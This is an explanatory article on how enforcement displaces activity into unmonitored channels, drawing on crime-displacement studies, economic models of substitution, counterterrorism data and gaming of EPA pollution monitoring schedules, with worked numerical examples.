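# How enforcement displaces activity into unmonitored channels

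## What displacement is

Displacement is the movement of an activity from a place or method where someone enforces a rule to one where enforcement is weaker or absent. The idea comes mostly from criminology, where a long-standing worry is that policing one street corner only moves drug dealing to the next. The same concern arises for tax collectors, financial regulators and employers, and more recently for developers who train and try to confine AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision).

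In banking, for example, US securities law requires brokers to preserve written messages about their business, which in effect confines those messages to systems the firm records. Staff at JPMorgan's brokerage arm, including senior supervisors, nevertheless discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email on their own devices from at least January 2018 to November 2020, and the firm preserved none of these messages. The firm admitted this and paid a fine in a settlement with the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described in the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures and Agrees to Pay $125 Million* (2021). The *Multi-firm review into off-channel communications* (2025), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, calls switching from a recorded system to an unrecorded one "channel hopping".

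Private messages by JPMorgan staff count as displacement only if staff avoided the firm's systems because the firm recorded them. Some staff presumably texted because everyone texts, and would have done so without any recording, so it is less clear than it looks how much of the private traffic was displacement.

### Channels, deterrence and diffusion

A channel is one way of carrying out an activity: a method, a place, a time, a tool or a jurisdiction. The bank's recorded chat system is a channel, and so is WhatsApp on a private phone. A channel is monitored if the enforcer can see and penalise the activity in it, and unmonitored if the enforcer mostly can't.

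When enforcement rises in one channel, activity there usually falls. Some of it stops because the expected penalty has gone up, which is called deterrence. Displacement is activity that appears in another channel because enforcement rose in the first. Usually both happen, with some people quitting and others moving.

Activity can also fall in places where nobody stepped up enforcement. *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (Clarke and Weisburd, 1994) gave this effect its usual name, diffusion of benefits. Its clearest example is a fleet of 80 double-deck buses in the north of England. Two buses had live cameras and three more had dummy cameras, yet vandalism dropped sharply across all 80, apparently because children knew that some buses had cameras but not which. Diffusion can also occur when offenders expect less reward. On one British housing estate, burglars had been after the cash in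 coin-fed gas and electricity meters. Replacing the meters only in homes that had already been burgled cut the risk across the whole estate, probably because burglars could no longer count on finding a meter worth the effort. The European Crime Prevention Network's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) treats displacement as the exception, often outweighed by diffusion and by crime that just stops.

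### The forms it takes

According to *Defining and Optimizing Displacement* (Barnes, 1995), the criminologist Thomas Reppetto distinguished five forms of displacement in 1976, and Robert Barr and Ken Pease added a sixth in 1990. The first five examples below come from *Displacement* (Hesseling, 1994), a review of 55 studies, and the last is invented.

- Place: after 100 extra officers went into one New York precinct, crime moved to one of the three areas next to it.
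- Time: after Detroit ordered juveniles indoors from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., the afternoon's share of reported crime rose from 13% to 22%.
- Target: when England required steering locks on new cars from 1971, the risk of theft for older cars almost doubled.
- Method: when London post offices put security screens between cashiers and customers, robbers took to threatening staff with firearms through the screen.
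- Type of offence: after a housing estate got security devices on its ground floors, thefts of vehicles there went up.
- Offender: police arrest a dealer, and somebody else takes over the corner.

Hesseling points out that the forms of displacement combine. A burglar may change neighbourhood, tools and working hours at once, which makes the full displacement very hard to trace.

The Detroit figures are shares of all reported crime, so the afternoon's share could rise without any increase in afternoon offences. If the curfew had cut crime at other hours and left afternoon crime unchanged, a fall of about 41% in total crime would have raised the afternoon's share from 13% to 22%. A curfew on juveniles seems unlikely to reduce crime that much, so it seems likely that some crime did move to the afternoon, but the shares aren't enough to determine how much.

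When police remove a drug dealer and another takes over, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* calls this replacement. It reserves "displacement" for changes offenders make so that they themselves can carry on. A definition based on channels also excludes the case if the newcomer sells on the same corner, because the activity hasn't changed channel and the effect of the policing simply didn't last. If the newcomer set up indoors to avoid the first dealer's fate, the channel-based definition would count it as displacement.

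### The displacement rate

How much moved, compared with how much went away? The displacement rate is a fraction:

displacement rate = (rise in other channels caused by the enforcement) ÷ (fall in the targeted channel)

Suppose people commit 80 acts in the targeted channel and 20 in all the others. After enforcement, the targeted channel falls to 20 acts and the others rise to 50. The rate is 30/60, or one half, and total activity drops from 100 to 70. In general, the drop in total activity equals the drop in the targeted channel multiplied by one minus the rate, which here is 60 × ½ = 30. An enforcer who watched only the targeted channel would see a 75% drop, although total activity fell by 30%.

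Keep the same fall from 80 to 20 and vary what happens elsewhere:

| Displacement rate | Other channels | Total activity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| −¼ | 20 → 5 | 100 → 25 | Diffusion: activity fell elsewhere too |
| 0 | 20 → 20 | 100 → 40 | Everything that left the channel stopped |
| ½ | 20 → 50 | 100 → 70 | Half of it moved |
| 1 | 20 → 80 | 100 → 100 | All of it moved |
| 1¼ | 20 → 95 | 100 → 115 | Enforcement increased the total |

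Displacement rates are sometimes below zero. At one university, thefts and vandalism in the car parks fell from 138 to 65 in the year after a camera went up. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that they fell just as much in the one car park the camera didn't cover.

Criminologists have a close relative of this fraction, the weighted displacement quotient, which Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson introduced in 2003. Ratcliffe and Breen (2011), in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, give the formula. Let A be the count of crimes in the targeted area, B the count in a surrounding buffer to which crime might move, and C the count in a control area that the operation shouldn't affect, with 0 for before and 1 for after:

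WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

The quotient has the opposite sign from the displacement rate. If the operation reduced crime in the targeted area, a quotient of −1 means that displacement cancelled the reduction, and a positive quotient means diffusion. If the control area stayed at 100, the numbers above give a quotient of 0.3/−0.6, or −½.

The control area corrects for crime that is rising anyway. Suppose crime there rises from 100 to 125 while the other figures stay the same. The quotient becomes 0.2/−0.64, or about −0.31. Without the operation, the buffer would have had 25 acts, so only 25 of its 50 are extra. The targeted area would have had 100, so the operation prevented 80 acts there rather than 60. The displacement rate falls from a half to under a third because some of the apparent displacement was part of the general rise in crime.

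### What looks like displacement

In a study that Hesseling reviews, Amsterdam drug dealers responded to enforcement in two streets by changing their locations and hours. They also wore disguises and spoke foreign languages so that officers wouldn't recognise them. Hesseling classes the disguises as a change of method, but it seems more useful to separate disguise from moving elsewhere. A disguised dealer on the same corner is still in front of the same officers, though they are less likely to recognise him, whereas a dealer two streets away is out of their sight. The two problems need different remedies. Some of the banks in the FCA's review extended their surveillance software to read emojis, which helps against staff who disguise what they write on recorded systems but not against staff who have moved off those systems. To find the latter, two of the banks looked for people who used the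 approved apps suspiciously little.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This can happen without any activity moving to another channel. If a bank judged its compliance team by how few breaches it found, the team could improve the number by looking less hard. The FCA makes a related point about its own figures, which is that a low count doesn't show that a bank's controls work. Three of the eleven banks reported no breaches, and another three accounted for 131 of the 178 reported. Displacement is one way a measure goes bad. In the worked example, the count in the targeted channel was a fair guide to total activity until the enforcer acted on it.

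Some rises elsewhere have nothing to do with the enforcement. In the mid-1980s, police in Newport News, Virginia, closed down a street-corner marijuana market, and some officials said that the dealers had moved to a corner nearby. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Don't be discouraged by the displacement doomsters* reports that other officers checked and found that the nearby dealers sold heroin, that none of them had worked at the marijuana market, and that their smaller market was the older of the two. Complaints about the first market had drawn attention to the second.

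Numbers can mislead in the same way. During a police campaign in Washington, D.C., that Hesseling describes, reported offences fell by 4,039 in the city and rose by 1,818 in the suburbs. Dividing the rise by the fall gives an apparent displacement rate of 0.45. Yet the researchers who studied the campaign concluded that crime had not moved to the suburbs, and if they were right, the rate was zero. Causation is the most important part of the definition, and a simple count can't establish it.

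### A hard case: the driver who slows only for cameras

*Behavioural effects of fixed speed cameras on motorways* (De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues, 2014) compared speeds before and after cameras were installed at two sites in Flanders. The study measured speeds at five points on each road, from 3 km before the camera to 3.8 km beyond it, and used other locations to control for general trends. At the cameras, average speed fell by 6.4 km/h and the odds of a driver exceeding the 120 km/h limit fell by 80%. Drivers braked abruptly and then accelerated away, and speeds on the road before and beyond the cameras hardly changed.

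The displacement rate here is about zero. Speeding fell in the targeted channel, which is the stretch under the camera, and stayed roughly the same in the other channels, which are the rest of the road. Drivers who return to their old speed after the camera are doing what they always did there. Displacement would require them to go faster beyond the camera than they used to, perhaps to make up lost time, and De Pauw and colleagues report only that speeds away from the cameras barely fell.

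This is deterrence, confined to a short piece of road and with almost no diffusion. A displacement rate of zero can accompany a very small effect on total activity, because the rate compares what moved with what left and doesn't measure how much activity was never in the targeted channel. The sensible response is the same as for displacement, which may be why people confuse the two. In the broadcaster VRT NWS's *Police outsmarted thousands of motorists dodging speed cameras*, Peter De Waele of the Belgian federal police explains that officers had noticed drivers braking and accelerating, so they put more cameras along the same stretch.

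Barnes describes a range of definitions of displacement in the literature. At the strict end, Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright counted burglars as displaced only if they would normally commit another offence on the same day as the one that failed. At the loose end, which Barnes associates with Barr and Pease, any offender who doesn't give up crime counts as displaced, no matter when the next offence comes. By that definition, every driver who speeds again has been displaced. This makes displacement almost inevitable, so an enforcer learns very little from finding it.

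### Benign and malign displacement

The displacement rate gives every act equal weight, regardless of harm. Barr and Pease argued that displaced crime may be less harmful, which they called benign displacement, or more harmful, which they called malign. The clearest benign case is robbers turning to petty theft. Displacement can also count as benign when crime spreads from a few repeatedly victimised people across a larger group, because the burden is more even, or when a street drug market moves from a residential area to a remote one. Malign displacement involves a shift to more serious offences or more vulnerable victims.

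The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also lists lower volume as a kind of benign displacement, with the example of 100 fewer crimes in the target area and 50 more in a comparison area. That is a displacement rate of one half, and it helps to keep this rate separate from the harm each act does. In the worked example, 60 acts left the targeted channel and 30 appeared elsewhere, so the enforcement reduced total harm unless each of the 30 did more than twice the damage of each of the 60. The harm ratio at which enforcement breaks even is always one divided by the displacement rate, so at a rate of one quarter, each displaced act would have to be four times as harmful as each act it replaced.

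Some cases are hard to classify as benign or harmful. After the screens went up in London's post offices, robberies fell from 266 in 1982 to 21 in 1985, but failed attempts increased, and most of those involved firearms threats. Fewer robbers got any money, but more of them may have threatened staff with guns. Whether that change is benign depends on how one weighs the fear caused to cashiers against the money stolen.

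Drug enforcement is often compared to squeezing a balloon, which only makes it bulge somewhere else. *Popping the balloon effect* (2012) argues that displacement is less extensive and less harmful than people often contend, and that where it may occur, policy should use it to delay the drug trade and deflect it to less harmful places and forms.

Moving an activity into an unmonitored channel does harm even when the activity is no worse than before. JPMorgan's staff may have written nothing on WhatsApp that they wouldn't have written on the firm's systems, but the SEC still lost evidence. When its investigators subpoenaed documents, the firm frequently didn't search its employees' personal devices, and the investigators never got some of what was on them.

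## Why pressure on one channel moves activity to another

Whether enforcement makes people stop or move depends mostly on the burden of their next-best option. In a simple economic model, each actor places a value on the act, and each channel carries a burden, which is the effort of using it plus the penalty the actor can expect there. The actor chooses the channel with the smallest burden and goes ahead if the act is worth more than that burden. Otherwise, the actor abstains.

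Suppose a hundred actors value an act at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 20. Channel A costs 2 and channel B costs 5, so the 90 actors who value the act at more than 2 all use A. Enforcement then raises the cost of A to 9, making B cheaper. The 75 actors who value the act at more than 5 move to B, and the other 15 stop. The displacement rate is 75/90, or 83%.

If B had cost 15, A, at 9, would still be cheaper, so 55 actors would stay in A, 35 would stop and none would move. With the same enforcement, total activity would fall to 55 rather than 75.

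| Cost of A | Cost of B | Use A | Use B | Stopped | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (before) | 5 or 15 | 90 | 0 | – | – |
| 4 | 5 | 80 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 0 | 75 | 15 | 83% |
| 9 | 15 | 55 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| 20 | 15 | 0 | 25 | 65 | 28% |

In this model, displacement happens all at once. While A costs less than 5, some actors stop, but nobody moves to B. Once A costs more than 5, everyone still active moves to B, and raising A's cost further has no effect because only B's cost now determines who acts. Real actors face different costs, so the change would be more gradual in practice. Still, an enforcer who sees no displacement under mild enforcement can't safely assume that tougher enforcement won't cause any.

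### The expected penalty

The economist Gary Becker built a theory of crime on this kind of comparison in 1968. In the reprinted version, *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than that of anything else they could do with their time and resources. If p is the probability of conviction, f the punishment and Y the gain from the offence, the expected utility is

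EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For someone who cares only about the average outcome, this reduces to Y − pf, where the expected penalty, pf, is the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. In the example, channel A might take effort worth 1 and carry a 10% chance of a penalty of 10, so the effort and expected penalty add up to 2. Raising either the chance to 80% or the penalty to 80 brings the total to 9.

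Closer monitoring of channel A and a harsher penalty with the same expected value can have different effects on people who like or dislike risk. According to Becker, people with judicial experience commonly believe that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. In the theory, this implies that offenders like risk, at least over the relevant range of punishments. If they do, closer monitoring drives them out of A more effectively than the harsher penalty.

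A harsher penalty also does little where enforcers rarely catch anyone. If B's cost of 5 is all effort, with no chance of getting caught, the cost stays at 5 even when the penalty is ten times larger. Two US laws of October 1984, one of which allowed up to life imprisonment for taking Americans hostage, may be a similar case. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, reports that the laws had no statistically detectable effect on terrorism against the United States. One explanation he gives is that most attacks took place abroad, where the US had captured few of the attackers.

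### Four conditions for displacement

The first condition for displacement is that people still want what the blocked activity gave them. If a phone locks itself, a driver who picked it up out of boredom may forget about it, but a courier who needs the next address will look for another way to read it.

Displacement also requires a substitute, another channel that serves the same aim and whose risk, effort and expense the actor will accept. Whether one exists depends on the aim as much as on the channel. A group that hijacks a plane to get prisoners released could take hostages in a building instead, but that wouldn't work for someone who hijacks a plane to get to Cuba.

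The actor must also be able to find the substitute. The worked example makes the strong assumption that everyone knows about B and what it costs.

Finally, the total savings from switching have to exceed the cost of switching. So far B has had only a cost per act, but many channels also need setting up. A smuggler may have to forge documents or establish a front company before the first shipment. Suppose B costs 40 to set up and 5 per act, against 9 per act for A. Each act in B saves 4, so it takes ten acts to recover the set-up cost. Somebody who plans only three acts therefore has no reason to switch, but somebody who plans a hundred would save 360 after set-up.

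### Why high-stakes actors move first

Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, works this out for importers who can evade customs duty by either of two methods. Let D be the duty an importer owes on all its goods and s the share of them it smuggles. Smuggling saves it Ds. A method has a fixed cost F and a variable cost cs², which rises faster than the share because smuggling on a large scale is harder to hide. The most profitable share is then D/2c, which leaves a net gain of D²/4c − F. If method 2 has a higher fixed cost than method 1 but a lower variable cost, switching to it pays when

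D > 2 × √[c₁c₂(F₂ − F₁) ÷ (c₁ − c₂)]

Suppose c starts at 100 for both methods, and only method 2 has a fixed cost, which is 8. Everyone uses method 1. Enforcement then doubles c for method 1 to 200, which puts the threshold for switching at 80. An importer that owes 40 stays with method 1 and cuts its smuggling from 20% of its goods to 10%. An importer that owes 120 switches to method 2, pays the fixed cost of 8 and still smuggles 60% of its goods.

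Importers that owe more also switch earlier as enforcement tightens. When c₁ is 120, only importers that owe more than about 139 switch. That threshold falls to 80 when c₁ reaches 200, but it never falls below about 57, so importers that owe less than that don't switch however strict enforcement becomes. As expected, Yang found that displacement in the Philippines was greater for goods with higher tariffs.

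Enforcement against one smuggling method can even increase the total amount smuggled. If method 2 has a lower variable cost than method 1 had before the enforcement, an importer that switches will smuggle a larger share of its imports than before. It hadn't switched earlier because method 2's fixed cost wasn't worth paying while method 1 was cheap.

### When weaker incentives are better

Economists who study pay face a closely related problem, in which a reward pulls effort into the measured activity rather than a penalty pushing activity out. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking,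 and written and oral communication. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave students the answers to questions on a statewide test.

Suppose the employer can measure the first task exactly and can't measure the second at all. If the worker does some of both, the best bonus per unit of effort on the first task is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ and C₂₂ describe how the worker's costs change with effort, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort the worker takes from the second task for each unit added to the first. So the bonus should equal the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it crowds out. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and the ratio is a half, the best bonus is 6 rather than 10. If B₂ is 24, the best bonus is −2, so the employer should discourage a useful task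 that it can measure perfectly. When the measurement is noisy, the bonus should usually be smaller still, because the bonus makes a risk-averse worker's pay unpredictable.

Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a home-improvement contractor whose work is worthless without attention to detail, which nobody can measure. The client can measure whether the work finishes on time. On a fixed fee, the contractor will put in a certain amount of effort and doesn't mind how it is divided, so the client can ask for care as well as speed. Any bonus for speed, however small, draws all the effort into finishing on time. This extreme result assumes that effort shifts freely between the tasks and that the contractor will do some work without a bonus. If effort shifted less freely, a small bonus would do only a little damage.

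An employer can also restrict what else the worker does, and should generally restrict it more when the work itself is harder to reward. A firm can tolerate personal business during working hours from a salesperson on commission, who already has a reason to sell. Stricter limits make sense for an official on a fixed salary, who has no such incentive.

The same reasoning applies to penalties, and Yang notes the resemblance. In the worked example, raising the cost of A to just under 5 leaves about 75 actors in A, where the enforcer can see them, while raising it to 9 leaves 75 actors in B, where it mostly can't. If the enforcer can't make B more costly, it does better to keep the cost of A just under 5, unless the acts are less harmful in B.

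### Substitutes and complements

Two channels are substitutes if making one harder or riskier to use increases activity in the other. They are complements if it reduces activity in both. For example, a gang might steal cars partly to use as getaway vehicles in robberies, in which case better car locks would make robbery harder too. The displacement rate would be negative, as it was for the buses with cameras, but here because the robbers had lost their means of escape.

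If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, the two tasks are complements, so C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus for test scores rises. It is 14 when B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and the ratio is −0.5. Whether strong incentives on a measured task do harm or good therefore depends on how that task relates to the unmeasured ones, and the same is true of enforcement.

### Metal detectors and hijackings

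US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. Before then, there had been an average of more than 16 aircraft hijackings a quarter worldwide. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) studied how the detectors affected both hijackings and other kinds of terrorism. Using quarterly data on transnational attacks from 1968 to 1988, they modelled the different types of attack jointly, so that the number of one type could depend on earlier numbers of the others. They then estimated how much each type rose or fell when a new policy came in.

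According to Sandler, the detectors were associated with 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, almost 12 more hostage incidents that didn't involve planes, and 7 more assassinations. The displacement rate is about 86% counting only the hostage incidents, and about 136% with the assassinations included, which would mean that attacks increased overall. But threats and incidents involving diplomats also fell, so the full rate is lower than 136%. Those falls suggest that some types of attack are complements. Perhaps a threat to hijack a plane frightens people only when actual hijackings are happening.

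Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) point out in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* that hijackings and other hostage-takings are plausible substitutes because both can bring ransom, prisoner releases and heavy media coverage. They add that terrorists mainly switched from hijackings to kidnappings, which had more casualties in the 1970s. This was malign displacement, so people might have been left worse off even if there were fewer new kidnappings than prevented hijackings.

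Protecting US embassies had a similar result. After the US fortified them in October 1976, attacks on its diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three. However, Sandler reports that assassinations of diplomats and military personnel rose, because attackers waited for them to leave the secured compounds.

The detectors may not explain all of the change in 1973, because other things made hijacking less attractive at about the same time. *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* (Landes, 1978) reports that the authorities caught every offender from 1973 to 1976, and that hijackers convicted between 1972 and 1974 received sentences of almost 30 years on average. Detectors probably helped with the arrests, but they don't explain the sentences. *Testing a Rational Choice Model* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) finds that detectors and police at checkpoints made new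 hijacking attempts less likely. That is evidence of deterrence, but it doesn't show whether the would-be hijackers took hostages elsewhere.

Hijackers' mixed motives are another reason for caution. Data on transnational terrorism include people who diverted planes to Cuba for asylum, and a kidnapping would not have served that purpose. If asylum seekers accounted for much of the drop in hijackings, then either nearly all the other hijackers switched to taking hostages, or some of the 12 extra hostage incidents had a different cause.

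Later research hasn't settled the matter. A 2006 meta-analysis by Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley, summarised by the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions, combined five studies of airport security. It found about 6.25 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time, but no statistically significant change in the total. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they largely analysed the same events, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Some terrorists probably did switch from hijacking to other attacks, but the rate is very uncertain.

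Since barriers protect only some targets, Sandler favours policies that reduce terrorists' resources, which should reduce every type of attack. These policies also have side effects. After the US bombed Libya in 1986, attacks on American and British interests jumped for about three months and took about a year to return to their earlier level.

Governments can also make peaceful behaviour more rewarding. If abstaining brought a benefit of 3 in the worked example, with A at 9 and B at 5, the number of actors using B would fall from 75 to the 60 who value the act at more than 8. The other 15 would abstain rather than move to another channel. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler warn that such rewards may encourage other groups to use violence to win concessions, and they know of only one empirical study of such policies, from Israel.

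### Actors who don't search for substitutes

The main objection to the choice model is that many people who break rules are impulsive, follow habits or know little about the enforcement they face. They don't compare channels, and if one is blocked they may not look for another.

Becker answers that the theory doesn't require perfect knowledge or very fast calculation. This is a reasonable defence of deterrence, since an actor only has to notice that something has become riskier. For displacement to occur, the actor must also think of another channel, learn how to use it and still want to go ahead, and an impulse may well have passed by then.

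How ignorance affects the displacement rate depends on what people don't know. In the original example, with A at 9 and B at 5, suppose that only 40 of the hundred actors, spread evenly over the range of values, have heard of B. Or suppose that everyone has heard of B but only 40 notice the enforcement.

| | Stay in A | Move to B | Stop | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows everything | 0 | 75 | 15 | 83% |
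| Only 40 know of B | 33 | 30 | 27 | 53% |
| Only 40 notice the enforcement | 54 | 30 | 6 | 83% |

Ignorance of B helps the enforcer by reducing total activity to 63 instead of 75. Ignorance of the enforcement leaves total activity at 84, and the rate stays at 83% because people who don't notice the enforcement neither stop nor move. Habit has much the same effect because people who carry on regardless are still in A when the enforcer catches them.

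In 2008 Yang wrote that existing studies typically found little or no displacement. That could be because most offenders didn't look for substitutes, or because they looked and found none worth switching to. The difference matters to an enforcer because, if good substitutes exist and offenders just haven't found them, displacement may still happen later.

One actor's discovery can also save others from having to search. Sandler observes that when the media report a new way around airport security, other terrorists can copy it with no effort of their own. Metal detectors don't pick up plastic guns or bottles of flammable liquid, and hijackers came to use both. In the early 1980s, a series of people seeking asylum in Cuba hijacked American domestic flights, many by threatening to set themselves on fire with liquid from a bottle.

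## How activity in an unwatched channel can be measured

When activity in the targeted channel falls from 80 acts to 20, as in the earlier example, total activity may have dropped to 40 or stayed at 100. The enforcer's records are identical in both cases because they cover only the targeted channel. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind won't show which is correct.

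The most direct way to measure activity in unwatched channels is to measure total activity independently and compare it with activity in the targeted channel. For example, chemists can estimate how much cocaine a city uses from its sewage, no matter who sold the drug or where. If the total falls from 100 to 70 while the targeted channel falls by 60, the other channels must have gained 30, even if nobody knows which channels they were. However, totals also change for unrelated reasons, and if the targeted channel is a small part of the total, displacement from it will be hard to see.

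The enforcer can also monitor likely substitutes, beginning before enforcement starts. In *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for police from the US Justice Department's COPS Office, the criminologist Rob Guerette recommends taking a baseline for each place or method to which crime might plausibly move. Before a city gates the alleys behind houses, for example, it should count burglaries through front doors, burglaries of businesses and nearby robberies. An enforcer who first checks a substitute after the crackdown and finds 50 acts there can't tell whether the number has risen.

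Evaluators compare with an untreated group because a baseline doesn't show what would have happened without the enforcement. In *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, Weisburd and Green re-examined a Minneapolis experiment that randomly assigned extra police patrols to half of 110 crime hot spots. Emergency calls about crime fell significantly at 13 of the 55 hot spots with extra patrols, but also at 7 of the 55 without. A rise in another channel also needs to be compared with an untreated group, since it might have happened without the enforcement.

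Finally, the enforcer can audit a random sample from a channel it doesn't normally watch. Suppose a bank with 1,000 staff inspects the private phones of 50, chosen at random, and finds business messages on 10 of them. The best estimate is that 200 staff use private phones for business, and the true number is probably between about 100 and 300. Repeating the audit after a change in the rules would show whether the practice had grown. This works only if staff don't know who will be inspected next, since anyone with a day's warning can delete the messages.

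### Air pollution on unwatched days

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, studied what happens when monitoring dates are known in advance. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on particulate matter, the fine particles in smoke, dust and exhaust. Most of the monitors draw air through a filter, which staff have to collect and take to a laboratory. By the EPA's 1993 estimates, a site cost about $41,000 a year to run daily and $21,000 to run every sixth day. From 2001 to 2013, 42% of the monitors ran every sixth day, on dates that the EPA published before the year began. A county that broke the limits could face stricter rules for its factories and lose federal highway money.

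The monitors took no readings on the other five days, so Zou used a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 every morning and estimates the particles in the air below from how they scatter and absorb sunlight. The study covered 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties over 13 years. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Levels were similar across the five unmonitored days and dropped only on the monitored day.

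Weekly rhythms can't explain a six-day pattern, because the monitored day falls on each day of the week equally often. Zou also looked for the gap in places where people had little or no reason to game the schedule.

| Sites | Gap between unmonitored and monitored days |
|---|---|
| Monitored every sixth day | 1.6% |
| Monitored every third day | Under 0.3%, not statistically significant |
| Monitored every day | None detected |
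| Six-day sites that later closed (490) | 2.1% while open, none after closing |
| Over 800 sites for hazardous pollutants with no legal limit, mostly on the six-day schedule | None detected |

Closures of monitoring sites are probably the most convincing test. The EPA's calendar still showed when a closed site would have taken readings, so Zou could compare the same places on the same cycle before and after the closure, with only the monitor gone.

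The gap was also largest when a county had the most to lose. It exceeded 7% when the previous month's fine-particle level had been above the annual limit, and was close to zero when the air had recently been clean. Factories don't usually have last month's readings, but local governments do and can act on them. Many issue warnings when they expect bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that a warning was about 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day, which accounts for about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. Large gaps were also more common in counties with a lot of wood-product manufacturing. Wood plants run at only about 60% of capacity, so they can choose when to produce, whereas many power stations run around the clock.

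To test whether this was displacement, Zou compared monitoring sites that closed with others in the same state that stayed open. After a closure, pollution rose on the days that had been monitored and barely changed on other days. Zou concludes that people had been suppressing pollution on monitored days rather than shifting it to other days. If so, the displacement rate was about zero, as it was for the drivers who slowed only for cameras.

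The evidence that pollution shifted to unmonitored days is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. If all the pollution that left the monitored day had spread evenly over the other five, a 1.6% gap would mean a fall of about 1.33% on the monitored day and a rise of only 0.27% on each of the others. A rise that small would be very hard to detect. Zou's basic estimate of the overall change in pollution after a closure was 0.87%, which wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Some shifting seems likely, since a sawmill with orders to fill would presumably cut the wood on another day. But a driver who heeds a warning may just skip the trip.

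Random monitoring dates are the obvious remedy, but filters take a lot of fieldwork, which is hard to organise at short notice. The EPA could draw random dates at the start of each year, but it would have to tell the local governments that run the monitors, and they might tell the polluters. Monitoring every third day seems to help a great deal, although Zou still found some gaming at such sites far from any daily monitor.

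### The weighted displacement quotient

Most evaluations of policing have only police counts from different areas to work with. Bowers and Johnson designed the weighted displacement quotient for such data in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity* (2003). It divides the change in the buffer area by the change in the target area, both measured relative to the control area.

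The COPS Office guide includes counts from a project in Lancashire, England, where police and their partners tackled crime in a deprived neighbourhood of mostly rented homes. They combined enforcement with youth work and better lighting and fencing. The fourth column below shows the count each area would have had if its crime had followed the trend in the control area.

| Area | Before | After | Expected after | Crimes prevented |
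|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target (A) | 207 | 110 | 214 | 104 |
| Buffer (B) | 178 | 157 | 184 | 27 |
| Control (C) | 308 | 318 | – | – |

The numerator is 157/318 − 178/308, or −0.084, and the denominator is 110/318 − 207/308, or −0.326, so the quotient is 0.26. The guide gives 0.411, which appears to be an arithmetic error. Both parts are negative because crime fell in both areas relative to the control. The positive quotient indicates diffusion, with about one fewer crime in the buffer for every four prevented in the target area.

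This reading of the sign assumes the project worked. If crime in the target area had risen relative to the control, the denominator would be positive and the sign would have the opposite meaning. If the target area had done about as well as the control, the denominator would be close to zero, and a few crimes in the buffer could produce a very large quotient.

Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, stresses that the quotient is only descriptive. It has no margin of error, which matters in Lancashire. If crimes occur independently of one another, the standard error is about 25 for the 104 crimes prevented in the target area and about 24 for the 27 in the buffer. Chance is very unlikely to explain the first figure, so the project almost certainly reduced crime in its own area. But chance could easily explain the second,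 so the buffer counts are compatible with a little displacement as well as with diffusion.

### What buffers and controls miss

A buffer detects only activity that moves a short distance. Cahill used the quotient to study the redevelopment of public housing in Milwaukee and Washington, D.C., with rings reaching 1,000 and 2,000 feet from each site. The Washington results consistently pointed to diffusion. But the housing authority there had moved residents to public housing across the city or given them vouchers to rent privately, and Cahill couldn't get their new addresses. If any crime moved with them, most of it would have fallen outside both rings. A buffer also misses changes in the type of crime, such as a burglar taking up online fraud, unless the evaluator counts the new type too.

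A wider buffer would catch more of the movement but make it harder to detect. At one of the Minneapolis hot spots, annual calls changed by 49, while the blocks within a two-block radius had 1,116 calls a year. If 49 calls had moved into those blocks, the total there would have risen by about 4%. Two annual counts of that size would typically differ by about 47 through chance alone. If only half of the 49 had moved, an evaluator would have to pool about 15 such sites before the rise was twice its standard error, and more if calls come in clusters, as they probably do. Weisburd and Green warn that studies of hot spots are therefore biased towards finding no displacement. A later trial of police patrols in Bogotá had a much larger sample.

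Displacement and diffusion can also cancel out. Some offenders may move around the corner while others avoid the whole neighbourhood, leaving the count in the buffer unchanged. The net count is good enough for estimating total crime, but it would mislead a police chief who wanted to know whether the next street needed protection.

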